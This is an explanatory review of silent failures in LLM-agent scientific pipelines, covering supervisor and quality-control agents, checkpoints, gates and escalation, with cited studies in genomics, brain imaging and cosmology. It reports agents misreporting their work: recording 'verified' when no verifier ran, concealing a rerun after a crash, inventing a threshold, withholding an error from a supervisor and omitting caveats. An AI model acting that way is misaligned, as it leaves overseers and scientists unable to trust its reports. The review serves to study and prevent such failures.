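# Supervisor and quality-control agents in LLM-driven scientific pipelines: how checkpoints and escalation limit silent failures

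## How agent-run scientific pipelines work and what a silent failure is

In an agent-run scientific pipeline, agents (programs built on large language models, or LLMs) plan, run and connect a series of data-analysis steps, while established scientific software does most of the calculating. Research groups have built such pipelines in fields including genomics, brain imaging, particle physics and astronomy. A pipeline can run to its last step, report no problem and still deliver a wrong result. Developers therefore add supervisor agents, quality-control agents, automatic file checks and rules for calling in a human.

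### Agents, tools and pipelines

An LLM by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running code or opening a file, and returns the results to the model before the model writes again. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a chat window by this closed loop, and call the surrounding software the harness. The harness also keeps the logs, retries failed actions and controls when a run stops.

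A tool is a function the model can call to start an external program. The developer gives the tool a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness reads the call, runs the program and returns the output to the model. A call to an image-alignment program might name two files and give a number for the smoothness of the result. The schema can guarantee that the smoothness value is a number, but not that it suits the scan.

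Scientific analyses usually need many such calls, and later ones use the files that earlier ones produced. This arrangement is called a pipeline. Computer scientists draw it as a directed acyclic graph, in which each step is a point, an arrow runs from a step to every step that reads its output, and no path loops back. An artifact is a file or dataset that a step produces for a later step or a reader. A deliverable is an artifact that leaves the pipeline as a result someone may rely on.

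Take a study that tries to tell from brain scans whether a person has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a task that Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*, gave to their multi-agent system NEXUS. A simplified pipeline has four steps:

1. Skull stripping deletes skull, scalp and eyes from the image and keeps the brain.
2. Alignment warps each brain onto a standard template, so that one set of coordinates means the same anatomical place in everybody.
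3. Connectivity estimation divides the brain into regions, averages the signal within each region at each moment of the scan, and calculates how closely every pair of averages rises and falls together.
4. A diagnostic classifier, a statistical model that has learned from people with known diagnoses, takes the resulting table and returns a prediction.

The third step produces more numbers than anyone will read. *Altered brain network topology in children with auditory processing disorder*, a 2022 study that used the same kind of estimation, divided each brain into 333 regions, which gives 55,278 pairs of regions per child.

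Real pipelines branch. The skull-stripped image might also feed a measurement of grey-matter volume that does not use connectivity. A bad connectivity table would not affect the volume measurement, but bad skull stripping can ruin both. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) starts from this branching structure, in which a defect in a shared early step can contaminate several deliverables while a sibling branch stays sound and worth keeping.

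Finding such a defect afterwards requires provenance, the record of which inputs, versions and steps produced an artifact. For the predicted diagnosis, this record covers the original scan, the template, the version of the alignment program and every setting used.

### What can be true of a file that is still wrong

Suppose that the skull-stripping program, with a setting too aggressive for one scan, removes part of the frontal lobe along with the bone. Acharya and colleagues distinguish four properties that calling the resulting file "good" could refer to, and any of them can fail while others hold.

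| Property | Meaning | How it fails in skull stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The step ran to its end and reported success | The program runs out of memory halfway |
| Integrity | The bytes match the digital fingerprint on record, and the step used the inputs that the record lists | Another process overwrites part of the image later |
| Availability | A version of the file exists and the pipeline can hand it on | The program saves no image |
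| Scientific validity | The content meets the needs of the analysis within a stated tolerance | The image lacks part of the frontal lobe |

The image with the missing tissue has the first three properties. The program ended normally, the file contains the bytes the program wrote, and it is in the location the alignment step reads from. Alignment may then stretch the truncated brain to fill the template. Connectivity estimation will compute values for the frontal regions from whatever tissue now lies there, so the table will have the right number of rows and columns, and the classifier will return a prediction that looks like any other.

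Unlike the other properties, validity depends on what the output is used for. A brain outline that is slightly too large may be good enough for an average over a large region but spoil a measurement of cortical thickness. Acharya and colleagues therefore set the scientific target, units and tolerances in a contract before the run, and forbid any agent to change them to make a result pass. They also restrict readers to the versions listed in a release manifest, even if the output folder contains others.

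Validity is also much harder to observe than a match between fingerprints, which a program can check in an instant. Acharya and colleagues label results valid or invalid using an oracle, a separate judge that holds the expected values and compares the result with them after the run. A patient's scan has no oracle because nobody has the exact correct outline of that brain, and an expert's drawing is the nearest substitute. Checks during a real analysis therefore mostly provide indirect evidence about validity, and they can pass an invalid result or flag a valid one.

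*El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes software for running scientific agents, similarly distinguishes structural validity (the data fit the declared format), procedural verifiability (someone can check the execution against a protocol) and scientific validity. Software can enforce the format and record the execution, but scientific validity requires domain knowledge and empirical evidence. Menzo and colleagues give the example of a particle's mass. Checking the value against a schema establishes that it is a decimal number, but physicists also need to know that it is a mass, and in which units and frame of reference. A number with the wrong convention would still fit the schema.

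### Loud and silent failures

In a loud failure, the step crashes or a program detects a missing or damaged file, and an error message reaches someone or something that can react. In a silent failure, the step ends without an error message, but its artifact is scientifically wrong. Of the four properties, completion holds but validity does not. Integrity and availability usually hold too, so checking them offers little protection.

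*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), which studies agents that query biological databases, defines a silent failure by three conditions: the tool call appears to succeed; the information returned is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task; and nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or the user. In the paper's example, a database interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". All 1,000 records may be correct, but the agent wrongly implies that the list is complete. A note saying "first 1,000 of 10,000" would have removed that error. This definition is a little wider than the one above because it counts an insufficient answer as a failure before anyone has drawn a false conclusion from it. Both definitions apply once a later step treats the partial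 list as complete.

A case from genetics shows how little may separate a silent failure from a visible one. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) describes an audit of ClawBio, a library of ready-made analysis routines for agents. One routine, which derives drug recommendations from a person's genes, received an input file with no genetic data. It returned "all-normal" results, with recommended dosages for 51 drugs. When Corpas and colleagues repeated the test on a later release, the routine stopped with a file-format error. It still could not assess a person whose data were missing, but it no longer returned results that looked valid.

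Some silent failures are harder to fix. Corpas and colleagues also describe an agent that chains two genomics programs with different default versions of the human reference genome. The resulting file gives the wrong positions for genetic variants but passes format validation. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a database query that runs without errors but groups the data by the wrong key. In astrophysics, *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) calls it "silent wrong computation" when valid code produces plausible but incorrect results. In each case, the program correctly followed instructions that were scientifically wrong.

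### Fixed workflows before agents

Silent failures occurred in scientific pipelines before agents ran them. For more than a decade, scientists have automated long analyses with workflow managers, programs that run a pipeline a person has specified in advance. *Sustainable data analysis with Snakemake* (Mölder, Jablonski and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most widely used. The scientist writes rules for making certain output files from certain input files. Snakemake starts from the file the user wants, finds the rule that produces it, then finds the rules that produce that rule's inputs, and so on back to the raw data. It works out this graph of steps from the file names. *Scalable Workflows and Reproducible Data Analysis for Genomics*, a 2019 review, explains that Snakemake also compares time stamps and reruns a step only if its output is missing or older than its inputs. Time stamps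 can show that a file is out of date, but not that its content is wrong.

Nextflow, another workflow manager, connects its steps through channels that carry data from one step to the next. According to *Watchdog*, a 2018 paper on a rival system, Nextflow by default kills all running processes when one of them raises an error, but a workflow's author can choose to let scheduled steps finish, ignore the error or resubmit the step. None of these responses occurs when a step produces a bad image without raising an error.

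Fixed workflows relied largely on a person reading a report to catch silent failures, although some, including Snakemake, let authors declare checks on output files. fMRIPrep, a standard workflow that covers the skull-stripping and alignment steps of the running example, produces the processed images and one visual quality report per person scanned. *nf-core/airrflow*, a Nextflow pipeline for immune-receptor sequences, reports how many sequences remain after each step, the quality of the raw reads and the version of each program. Snakemake can bundle results with the code, parameters and software behind them. Mölder and colleagues want readers to be able to judge for themselves whether an analysis is "not only technically, but methodologically valid".

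Provins, MacNicol and colleagues (2023), in *Quality control in functional MRI studies with MRIQC and fMRIPrep*, set out a protocol in which people assess the images one by one. They note that quality control takes so much time that practice varies widely between laboratories, and some consider it too onerous. In a careful example described in *Caltech Conte Center, a multimodal data resource for exploring social cognition*, three raters divided the fMRIPrep reports among themselves, about a third each, and looked for visual artifacts, alignment errors, poor separation of tissue types and badly corrected distortion. They set their threshold to catch gross errors, not minor inaccuracies. Even here, a typical report had one reader, who saw it after the processing had ended.

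### What changes when agents run the steps

In a fixed workflow, a developer chooses the programs and their order before the data arrive, whereas an agent makes such choices during the run. Corpas and colleagues list four kinds of decision an agent makes: which tools to use, how to set their parameters, what to do about errors and whether the output is acceptable. To tell the two apart, they propose giving the system the same input but disturbing an intermediate result, for instance by making a tool return an unexpected error. A system that carries on exactly as before is not an agent. In their example, the index file for a program that matches DNA fragments to a reference genome is in an incompatible format, and the agent rebuilds the index and continues without asking anyone.

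Such repairs save time, but they also remove a chance for human inspection. In a fixed workflow, a person often reads the logs after a crash and may notice more than the immediate cause. Suppose the alignment program crashes because skull stripping has left a nearly empty image. The agent should correct the skull stripping. If it instead loosens a setting in the alignment program until the crash goes away, the image is still nearly empty, but the failure is now silent.

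Agents that write their own code also create more testing work. A laboratory can test a fixed workflow once and then use it on thousands of scans, but new code has to be tested each time. Menzo and colleagues describe a range of designs. At one end, the agent writes arbitrary code, and someone has to validate each new implementation. At the other, the agent can only call tools that experts have already validated, so what remains to be checked is whether it called the right tools, with the right settings, in a sensible combination. The mixed-up reference genomes are an example of a wrong combination of programs that can each work correctly.

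The volume of results is growing faster than people's capacity to check them. Corpas and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from building analyses to validating them, and that agents help novices produce results but not judge them. They say that human-run exome analysis (the study of the protein-coding part of the genome) fails mainly through configuration errors and version conflicts, while the agent-run version fails mainly through silent, plausible-looking errors. They present this comparison as qualitative and give no measurements to support it. They also see an advantage in agents, which can run two independent programs on the same data and compare the answers, a precaution that a hurried analyst might skip.

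Provenance records also have to cover the agents' actions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that the call to the model has become a node in the graph, because one agent's output serves as another's input. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends an existing web standard for provenance to record agents' actions alongside ordinary processing steps, so an investigator can trace bad data back through the decisions that spread it. The record has to come from the execution, not from the agent's account of it. In one example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, the agent explains that its analysis left out trial accounts, but the query that ran includes them.

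### The five controls

An artifact meets the controls in roughly this order. The supervisor agent plans the work and assigns each step to a specialist agent. When the specialist agent has written the file, the pipeline reaches a checkpoint, where the artifact is examined before the next step may use it. Validators are ordinary code, and each tests one stated condition, for example that the stripped brain has a plausible volume. A quality-control (QC) agent judges what is hard to write down as a condition, such as whether the outline follows the edge of the cortex. The gate is the rule that determines from these findings whether the artifact passes, goes back for repair, stays out of the results or stops the run. If the agents at that step cannot settle a failed check, or if two checks disagree, escalation sends the case to the supervisor agent or a human. Designs differ in who has final authority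 over releasing a result. In Acharya and colleagues' design, fixed code has that authority, and the language model may withhold a result but cannot release one that the code has blocked.

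## How silent failures arise, how often they are found and how they spread

Silent failures have at least six origins: a wrong computation in valid code, a wrong parameter or unit, a stale or mismatched input, invented or substituted data, evidence that an agent collects and then ignores, and a claim that goes beyond what the agent computed. The origin largely determines which control can catch the failure. A validator that only reads files can reject a brain volume of zero, but it will not detect that an agent ignored a contradictory result.

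### Wrong computations and wrong units

Rawat and Flek's *Plausible but Wrong* tests CMBAgent, an open-source team of agents for cosmology, on eighteen tasks. The Denario project uses CMBAgent to do research and automatically turns the results into finished manuscripts, so an unnoticed error can end up in a paper.

Fourteen of the tasks use CAMB, an established program that predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) from cosmological parameters. Each task is to produce a curve that can be compared with a reference curve. This one-shot setting has no planning or review stage. Rawat and Flek ran each task ten times on each of three systems, for 420 runs in all: a direct call to the language model GPT-4o-mini, CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation, and CMBAgent with an agent that consults the documentation.

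A run scored zero unless it produced a file with at least two columns of numbers and 95% of the expected range and points. If it did, its score was the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the parameters in the code and one for how closely the curve matched the reference. A run with correct parameters therefore still scored zero if its curve was entirely wrong.

| System | Runs with a file of the right shape | Mean final score | Most common outcome |
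|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 | No valid output (about 91%) |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 | Wrong computation (about 47%) |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 | Correct |

The paper's abstract contrasts 0.85 with about 0 "without context", but the figure of about 0 is for the bare model. The sixfold improvement it reports is from 0.15 to 0.85.

The bare model mostly failed in obvious ways. CMBAgent without documentation was more capable, and its failures were harder to see. In nearly half its runs, the file had the right shape and the settings were at least roughly right, but the curve was wrong. A check that the file exists and has enough rows would have passed all of those runs.

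Documentation removed most of these errors, but two tasks still went badly. In one, CMBAgent had to calculate how well a cleaning procedure removes the distortion that gravity causes in the background light. It calculated the value correctly for each angular scale but then averaged the values into a single number, and scored 0.02. In the other, most runs omitted an option that makes CAMB return the spectrum without its customary scaling factor, so the amplitude was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Every run also left out the contribution from gravitational waves, and the score was 0.09. Rawat and Flek attribute both failures to the documentation, which does not prescribe units or later processing for these quantities.

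The remaining four tasks used the deep-research setting, in which CMBAgent's agents plan an analysis, carry it out in steps, criticise it and retry failed steps. Rawat and Flek ran each task five times and compared the answers with published values. They designed two of the tasks as stress tests in which the data could not fully answer the prompt.

One of these prompts asked for a fit to supernova distances with two free parameters, the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, which is the universe's present rate of expansion. The four completed runs gave a dark-energy share of 0.722, against a published 0.720. These data cannot determine the Hubble constant without independent knowledge of the supernovae's true brightness, but CMBAgent reported it as a measurement, in one run as 69.99 ± 0.34, and gave no warning.

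Rawat and Flek call the Hubble constant an unauthorised addition, which is unfair because their own prompt asks for it. They also say that the value only reflects the range they allowed, from 50 to 90, but the error bar seems too small for that. The value more likely comes from a supernova brightness already assumed in the distance table. Either way, CMBAgent should have warned the reader.

The other stress test was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. The five estimates differed by a factor of about 800, and none was close to the published value. Three runs also gave physically implausible values for how tightly the dark matter is concentrated. In one of these, the fitted curve still looked acceptable against the observed rotation speeds, so a reader who judged by the plot would have approved it. One run mentioned the elongated shape of its uncertainty region,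 a sign that the data could not separate mass from concentration, but none of the runs' estimates came with a caveat.

The last two tasks had no such trap, but required several stages to stay consistent. In a study of exoplanets, the agents had to find the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and radius changes. The published value is 127 Earth masses. Two runs came close and a third gave 203. A fourth reported the logarithm of the mass as 4.94 without making the base clear. This means about 140 Earth masses, a reasonable answer, if the logarithm is natural, but about 87,000 if it is base ten. A later step that used the wrong base would not raise an error. In a study of galaxies that bend light, only one of five runs produced usable output. Its estimates of the stars' speeds were about 5% higher than the observed values, and the agent did not mention the discrepancy.

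Rawat and Flek graded CMBAgent as failing on disclosure in all four tasks. Each task had at most five runs and the grading was partly qualitative, so these results are more useful as examples of silent failures than as a measure of how often they occur. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher. But if the documentation omits the unit convention, a better model would still need another source for it.

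### Mismatched inputs and invented data

An agent can also run the right program with the right settings on the wrong input, as with the mixed reference genomes described earlier. In a hypothetical example from *Mozi* (2026), which presents an agent system for drug discovery, an agent selects a protein isoform (one of several versions of a protein that a gene can produce) that is unrelated to the disease. The search for molecules that bind to it may run for hours without error, but the hits will be useless. Stale inputs cause similar problems. For example, an agent may repair the skull stripping of a brain scan while the alignment step still reads yesterday's image. Both files show the same person's brain in the same format, and only the provenance record distinguishes them.

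Agents sometimes make up missing information instead of reporting that it is missing. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the developers of a platform for research agents, describes cases from 35 test campaigns. In one, a check required a numerical threshold for refuting a hypothesis. The topic was historical and had nothing to measure, so the model invented a rule that a 20-year gap counted as refutation. In another, an agent recorded the status "verified" although no verifier had run. The developers have an interest in reporting such cases because they sell a remedy, and they give no failure rates. Still, the invented threshold shows that a required field in a checkpoint can push a model to make up its content.

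### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two kinds of harness. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace (the record of a run) as hypotheses, evidence, tests, judgments, updates or commitments, and mark which steps depended on which. They counted evidence as ignored when an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it.

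This happened in 68% of traces. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief, and it applied several independent tests to one hypothesis in only 7%.

The 68% is the share of traces in which the pattern occurs, not an error rate, and many of those traces may end in a correct answer. The pattern was most common, at 82%, in tasks that follow a known procedure, and the best agents came close to full marks on the easier versions of some of these. An agent following a good procedure can reach a correct answer without looking at the intermediate results, as long as none of them is bad. One of the models under study also produced the labels. Two human experts annotated traces too, but they confirmed a different finding, that performance declines from retrieving information to execution, then reasoning, then validation.

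Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in agents' success, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. They conclude that work on the harness alone cannot fix the problem. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested only two harnesses, both ordinary loops of reasoning and tool calls. They did not test harnesses in which separate validators and gates can stop a run.

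*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests the use of evidence more directly, and on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers removed the evidence behind the expected answer from data-analysis tasks, so an agent that relied on the data should have reported that the data no longer settled the question. Agents did so in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the expected answer, so in only about 6% of all runs did an agent report the gap and not give the expected answer. When the researchers reversed the evidence instead, agents followed it in 61% of runs. In 30%, the agent kept the old answer and still received credit, so a benchmark that scores only final answers would have missed the problem.

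### Claims that go beyond the computation

An agent can run a sound computation and still write a faulty report by misdescribing it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines 540 judgments of papers written by research agents. The benchmark's official judge recorded an integrity failure in 450 cases, incomplete work in 86 and work below a scientist's standard in the other four, so none passed. The most frequent faults concerned how well the paper matched the work behind it. Papers failed 52% of the counted criteria on whether the text agreed with the code, and 38% of those on whether a reader could trace the numbers to their source. Selective reporting was much rarer, at 5%. The judge's verdicts were stable across repeated runs, but this does not establish that they were correct.

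A *Journal of Medical Internet Research* study found a similar gap between an agent's calculations and its written reports, according to a summary in Yesil Science's *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis* (2026). The researchers gave an agent, identified in the summary only as Anthropic's Claude, the records of 7,802 patients with a degenerative eye disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital. Over 27 runs, the agent proposed research questions, drew up statistical plans and wrote the analysis code. All nine plans named the right statistical framework, and in 17 completed runs the survival estimates nearly matched human-validated values. But only 8 of the 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory, and two runs contained major, clinically meaningful errors.

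The agent also had trouble carrying units through the calculation, and it hid that it had rerun an analysis after a crash. Separate runs repeated the same coding errors, so a team that compared two runs could have found that they agreed on a wrong number.

### How often anyone notices

The number of silent failures a study finds depends heavily on how it defines an error. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which tests a drug-discovery agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, counts an operational error when a tool interaction visibly fails, for example through a timeout, malformed input or a missing file. This definition works well for measuring recovery from crashes, but it excludes nearly all the failures described above.

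Benchmarks with known answers reveal more. *Crucible* (2026) classifies the failed answers of 14 models on chemistry tasks. In the analysis stage, the most frequent error was giving the wrong isomer, a molecule with the correct formula but its atoms in a different arrangement. A validator that compared only the formula or the total mass would miss this error. We cannot tell from these studies how many such errors go undetected in ordinary research, where the correct answers are unknown.

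An earlier, more general paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), sorts failures by what the agents did. Its taxonomy, MAST, is based on runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and contains 14 failure modes in three groups: faults of system design, such as an agent that disregards the task specification; misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds information; and gaps in verification. Foster's lecture course at the University of Chicago, *AI Agents for Science*, illustrates the withholding of information with a software team. An agent learns from a clear error message that a login requires an email address but does not tell the supervisor agent, which orders retries until time runs out.

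MAST's verification group covers stopping too early, checking too little and checking incorrectly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives their shares as 6.2%, 8.2% and 9.1%, which together make up nearly a quarter of all failures. It presents these as counts from its own agents, but they probably come from Cemri and colleagues, because its figures match MAST's wherever they can be compared. The MAST runs mostly involved programming, mathematics and general assistance, so the shares may be quite different in a laboratory. MAST also has no separate category for a wrong unit or a stale file. Such an error would appear only under the agent behaviour that caused it or let it pass.

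### How faults add up over a run

When a faulty output goes unnoticed, later steps build on it. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, written for BioPharma Dive, Mukherjee (2026) reports a case that began with an ordinary question about a molecule's known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going, and Mukherjee asks what happens when the next decision rests on a wrong answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages gave a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence.

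A simple calculation shows how quickly rare faults add up. Suppose that a pipeline has ten steps and that each has a 3% chance of a silent fault. Each step is sound with probability 0.97, so the chance that all ten are sound is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.97^10 ≈ 0.74

If each step has a 3% chance of a fault, about 74% of ten-step runs are free of faults and 26% contain at least one. For a fault rate *p* and *n* steps, the share of fault-free runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 3% is only an illustration, since none of the studies above measured a rate per step.

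| Silent faults per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

If a checkpoint after every step caught 80% of the faults and the pipeline repaired each one it caught, the fault rate per step would fall from 3% to 0.6%, and 94% of ten-step runs would be free of faults.

The formula assumes that faults are independent, but real faults often share a cause. If one misunderstood unit convention, present in 3% of runs, corrupted all ten steps, 97% of runs would be clean and the rest would be wrong at every step. Errors that recur between runs, as in the clinical study, also make repetition a weaker safeguard. If each attempt at a step had a 3% chance of being faulty, two independent attempts would both be faulty in only 0.09% of cases, but two attempts that always failed in the same cases would both be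 faulty in 3%. A checker that shares the worker's errors is a weaker safeguard for the same reason.

Treating 74% as the share of correct results also assumes that no later step cancels a fault or makes it harmless. Averaging over a large region, for example, can make it harmless that a brain outline is slightly too large. If half of all faults disappeared in this way, about 86% of ten-step runs would give correct results. *Mozi*'s claim that errors "accumulate multiplicatively" applies to the chances that each step is sound, but not necessarily to the size of an error, which may grow, shrink or stay the same as it passes through the pipeline.

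Measurements of longer runs give this picture only weak support. In *Beyond fabrication*, papers that met the integrity criteria took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2 hours, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for which agent had worked on which task. However, hours are a poor measure of how many steps a run took, since one slow simulation can take longer than twenty quick calculations.

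### One faulty ancestor, several wrong results

Modelling a pipeline as a single chain of steps understates the damage a fault can do when the pipeline branches. For example, the skull-stripped brain image might feed three deliverables: a predicted diagnosis, a measurement of grey-matter volume and a map of cortical thickness. For simplicity, each deliverable has two further steps of its own, every step has a 3% chance of a silent fault and, as before, no fault is cancelled later.

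Each deliverable depends on three steps and is sound in about 91% of runs. If each branch did its own skull stripping, with independent faults, all three deliverables would be wrong together in only about 0.07% of runs. With one shared image, all three are wrong in about 3% of runs, roughly 45 times as often. However, all three are also sound more often with a shared image, in 81% of runs compared with 76% for separate branches, because seven steps have to go right instead of nine. The average number of wrong deliverables is the same in both designs, but sharing concentrates them in fewer runs.

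When one early error makes several later results wrong, those results can mislead a careful reader because they seem to confirm each other. If skull stripping has removed part of the frontal lobe, the volume measurement may show a small frontal lobe and the thickness map a thin frontal cortex, although both findings come from the same missing tissue. A check on the volume measurement could at best stop that one wrong result, whereas a check on the stripped image could stop all of them. Benchmarks with injected faults can test whether a pipeline catches such an error before it spreads.

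The shared source of error may also lie outside the pipeline. Foster's list of possible failures includes a scientific agent that edits a calibration file and so introduces a systematic bias across instruments or simulations. Every analysis that uses the file would inherit the bias, including those by people who never worked with the agent.

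## What a supervisor agent does and how it goes wrong

A check on the skull-stripped brain image protects the later steps only if the pipeline runs it before alignment. In many agent-run pipelines, the supervisor agent decides when to run such a check. It also decides which steps to take, which specialist agent takes each one, and what to do with the results.

Developers use "supervisor" for two different jobs, and we can infer little about how well one is done from evidence that the other is done well. A directing supervisor plans the work, assigns it and decides what follows from each report. A monitoring supervisor watches other agents' actions while they run and steps in when something looks wrong, for example when an agent keeps repeating the same tool call, but it doesn't assign any work.

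### One cycle in NEXUS

NEXUS, the brain-imaging system, has a supervisor and four specialists. The data awareness agent reads folders and metadata, and the processing agent writes and runs image-processing scripts. The quality control agent judges scans before and after processing, and the downstream analysis agent trains the diagnostic classifier. All five run on GPT-5.2. The specialists cannot contact each other, so every message goes through the supervisor, which may call only one of them at a time.

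Han and colleagues publish the trace of one run on ADHD-200, a public collection of brain scans from several sites. Its opening shows a full cycle:

1. **Read the objective.** The prompt asked for a preprocessing pipeline, a trained model that predicts the diagnosis and a script that applies the model to new people. It left the method open.
2. **Inspect the data.** The data awareness agent found scans from 160 people, with scanner settings that differed between sites.
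3. **Split the work.** The supervisor planned to check the raw scans, try a pipeline on a few people and only then process everyone.
4. **Choose a specialist.** For the trial, it called the processing agent.
5. **Send the instruction.** It asked for fMRIPrep to be run on ten people whose raw scans had passed.
6. **Receive the report.** The processing agent replied that all ten were complete and the expected files were present.
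7. **Update the plan.** The supervisor had the quality control agent look at the ten results. When all ten passed, it ordered the full run.

The supervisor then repeated the cycle with other software. It tried an FSL-based pipeline, dropped it after a failed check, tried an AFNI-based one and finally kept fMRIPrep. Complete runs averaged 25 exchanges between agents and 54 hours on ADHD-200, and 26 exchanges and 38 hours on ADNI, a collection of scans for Alzheimer's research. Model fees came to less than ten dollars per run.

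Because the supervisor is the only link between specialists, it has to pass on details that it does not use. The quality control agent needs the exact location and naming pattern of every file it judges. According to the supervisor's prompt, if this agent asks for a path, the processing agent has probably already supplied it and the supervisor has failed to pass it on. In the published ADNI run, the quality control agent stopped to ask which files to use, and the supervisor told it. But the quality control agent's prompt also includes an instruction to skip a check if the data never arrive, so a check can be missed because the supervisor forgot to pass on a path.

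Specialist agents can also object to an instruction. If the supervisor tells the processing agent to give a skull-stripped image to a program that needs the skull, the agent must stop and report the conflict. This protects against instructions that contradict a tool's documentation, but not against instructions that every tool accepts but that are wrong for the study.

### Five agents against one

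To test whether the division of labour helps, Han and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. They ran each variant five times on a subset of 20 people from each collection and stopped any run after 12 hours. One variant gave all the roles to a single agent, while the others kept the team but changed how it worked. The table gives totals across the two collections.

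| Variant | Completed runs (of 10) | Errors | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEXUS | 10 | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| One agent for everything | 9 | 38 | 15 (39%) |
| Every tool description in every prompt | 10 | 38 | 22 (58%) |
| Separate tool calls instead of scripts | 0 | 54 | 16 (30%) |
| No ready-made imaging functions | 2 | 89 | 25 (28%) |

The single agent made more than three times as many errors as the team and recovered from a far smaller share of them. On ADNI, it recovered from 5 of 16 errors (31%). Han and colleagues attribute this to overload, since one agent has to track both the overall plan and the details of every script. That is plausible, and the variant with overfull prompts supports it, since it also made more errors than the full system.

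Using a team, though, made little difference to whether runs finished. The single agent completed nine of ten runs, whereas teams without scripts or without ready-made functions mostly ran out of time. A developer who can make only one of these improvements should probably start with well-tested functions rather than a supervisor.

The single agent completed all five ADNI runs despite 11 unrecovered errors in total, so completion does not show that a run was free of errors. In the first run, the agent made five errors, recovered from none and still produced every deliverable. It is unclear whether those errors damaged the classifier, because Han and colleagues measured execution stability but not predictive performance in this ablation.

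Most of the counted errors are loud, such as wrong arguments, crashing code, missing files and exhausted memory. The error types also include some silent ones: code that runs but carries out the wrong procedure, invented results, and people who return to the sample after a check has excluded them. But an error was counted only if someone noticed it, and nobody compared the deliverables with a correct answer. NEXUS's recovery rate of 100% therefore means that it recovered from every counted error, and a bad alignment that nobody noticed would not have lowered the rate.

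### Choosing the wrong specialist

A supervisor can choose between specialists based on the form of the data. *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes PANGAEA-GPT, which finds and analyses datasets in PANGAEA, an archive of more than 400,000 earth-science datasets. Before the supervisor plans, the software reads each dataset's metadata and sets five yes-or-no flags for whether the data have geographic coordinates, form a grid, include depth, include time and exceed a size limit.

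The flags are included in the supervisor's prompt and determine which agent receives the data. A grid with a depth axis goes to the "oceanographer" agent, which can handle large arrays and fetch ocean and climate data from outside services. A plain table without coordinates goes to the "dataframe" agent, which does statistics and is not allowed to draw plots. Other specialists handle biodiversity, figures and the written report. The supervisor must not send a multidimensional array to an agent built for tables, even if the user's wording suggests it. A cap on the number of iterations keeps the supervisor from planning and retrying forever, but it does not check the quality of the work completed by then.

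Another option is to let the model choose a specialist based on the wording of the request. Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science*, with an assistant for catalyst research. (They are a different group from the one behind *Structure Before Intelligence*.) Their supervisor chooses among six specialists, for literature, data analysis, hypotheses, simulation, image segmentation and uncertainty. They tested it on 120 requests written by two language models, 20 for each specialist.

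The supervisor chose the correct agent in 108 cases, or 90%. It did worst on simulation requests, routing 15 of 20 correctly. One request asked for a statistical analysis of particle sizes "from my tracking results". It should have gone to the segmentation agent, which tracks particles in videos, but the supervisor sent it to the data analysis agent, apparently because of the word "analysis". The word "job" probably caused similar errors, because the simulation, segmentation and uncertainty agents all submit their calculations as jobs to the same computing system. A couple of simulation requests reached no specialist.

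Most of the misrouted requests still received an answer. A task counted as successful if a reply arrived within ten minutes and was neither empty nor a refusal. By this standard, 117 of the 120 tasks succeeded, but only 108 went to the right specialist, so at least nine of the successful tasks were misrouted. A user may have no reason to suspect that the wrong agent wrote the reply.

The 90% figure also depends on the assistant's own account of what it did. Acharya, Sharma and colleagues added a line to each request asking the system to name the agents and tools it had used, then scored the routing from its reply. The execution log would be better evidence. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may route better, but two specialists with overlapping descriptions would still make mistakes more likely.

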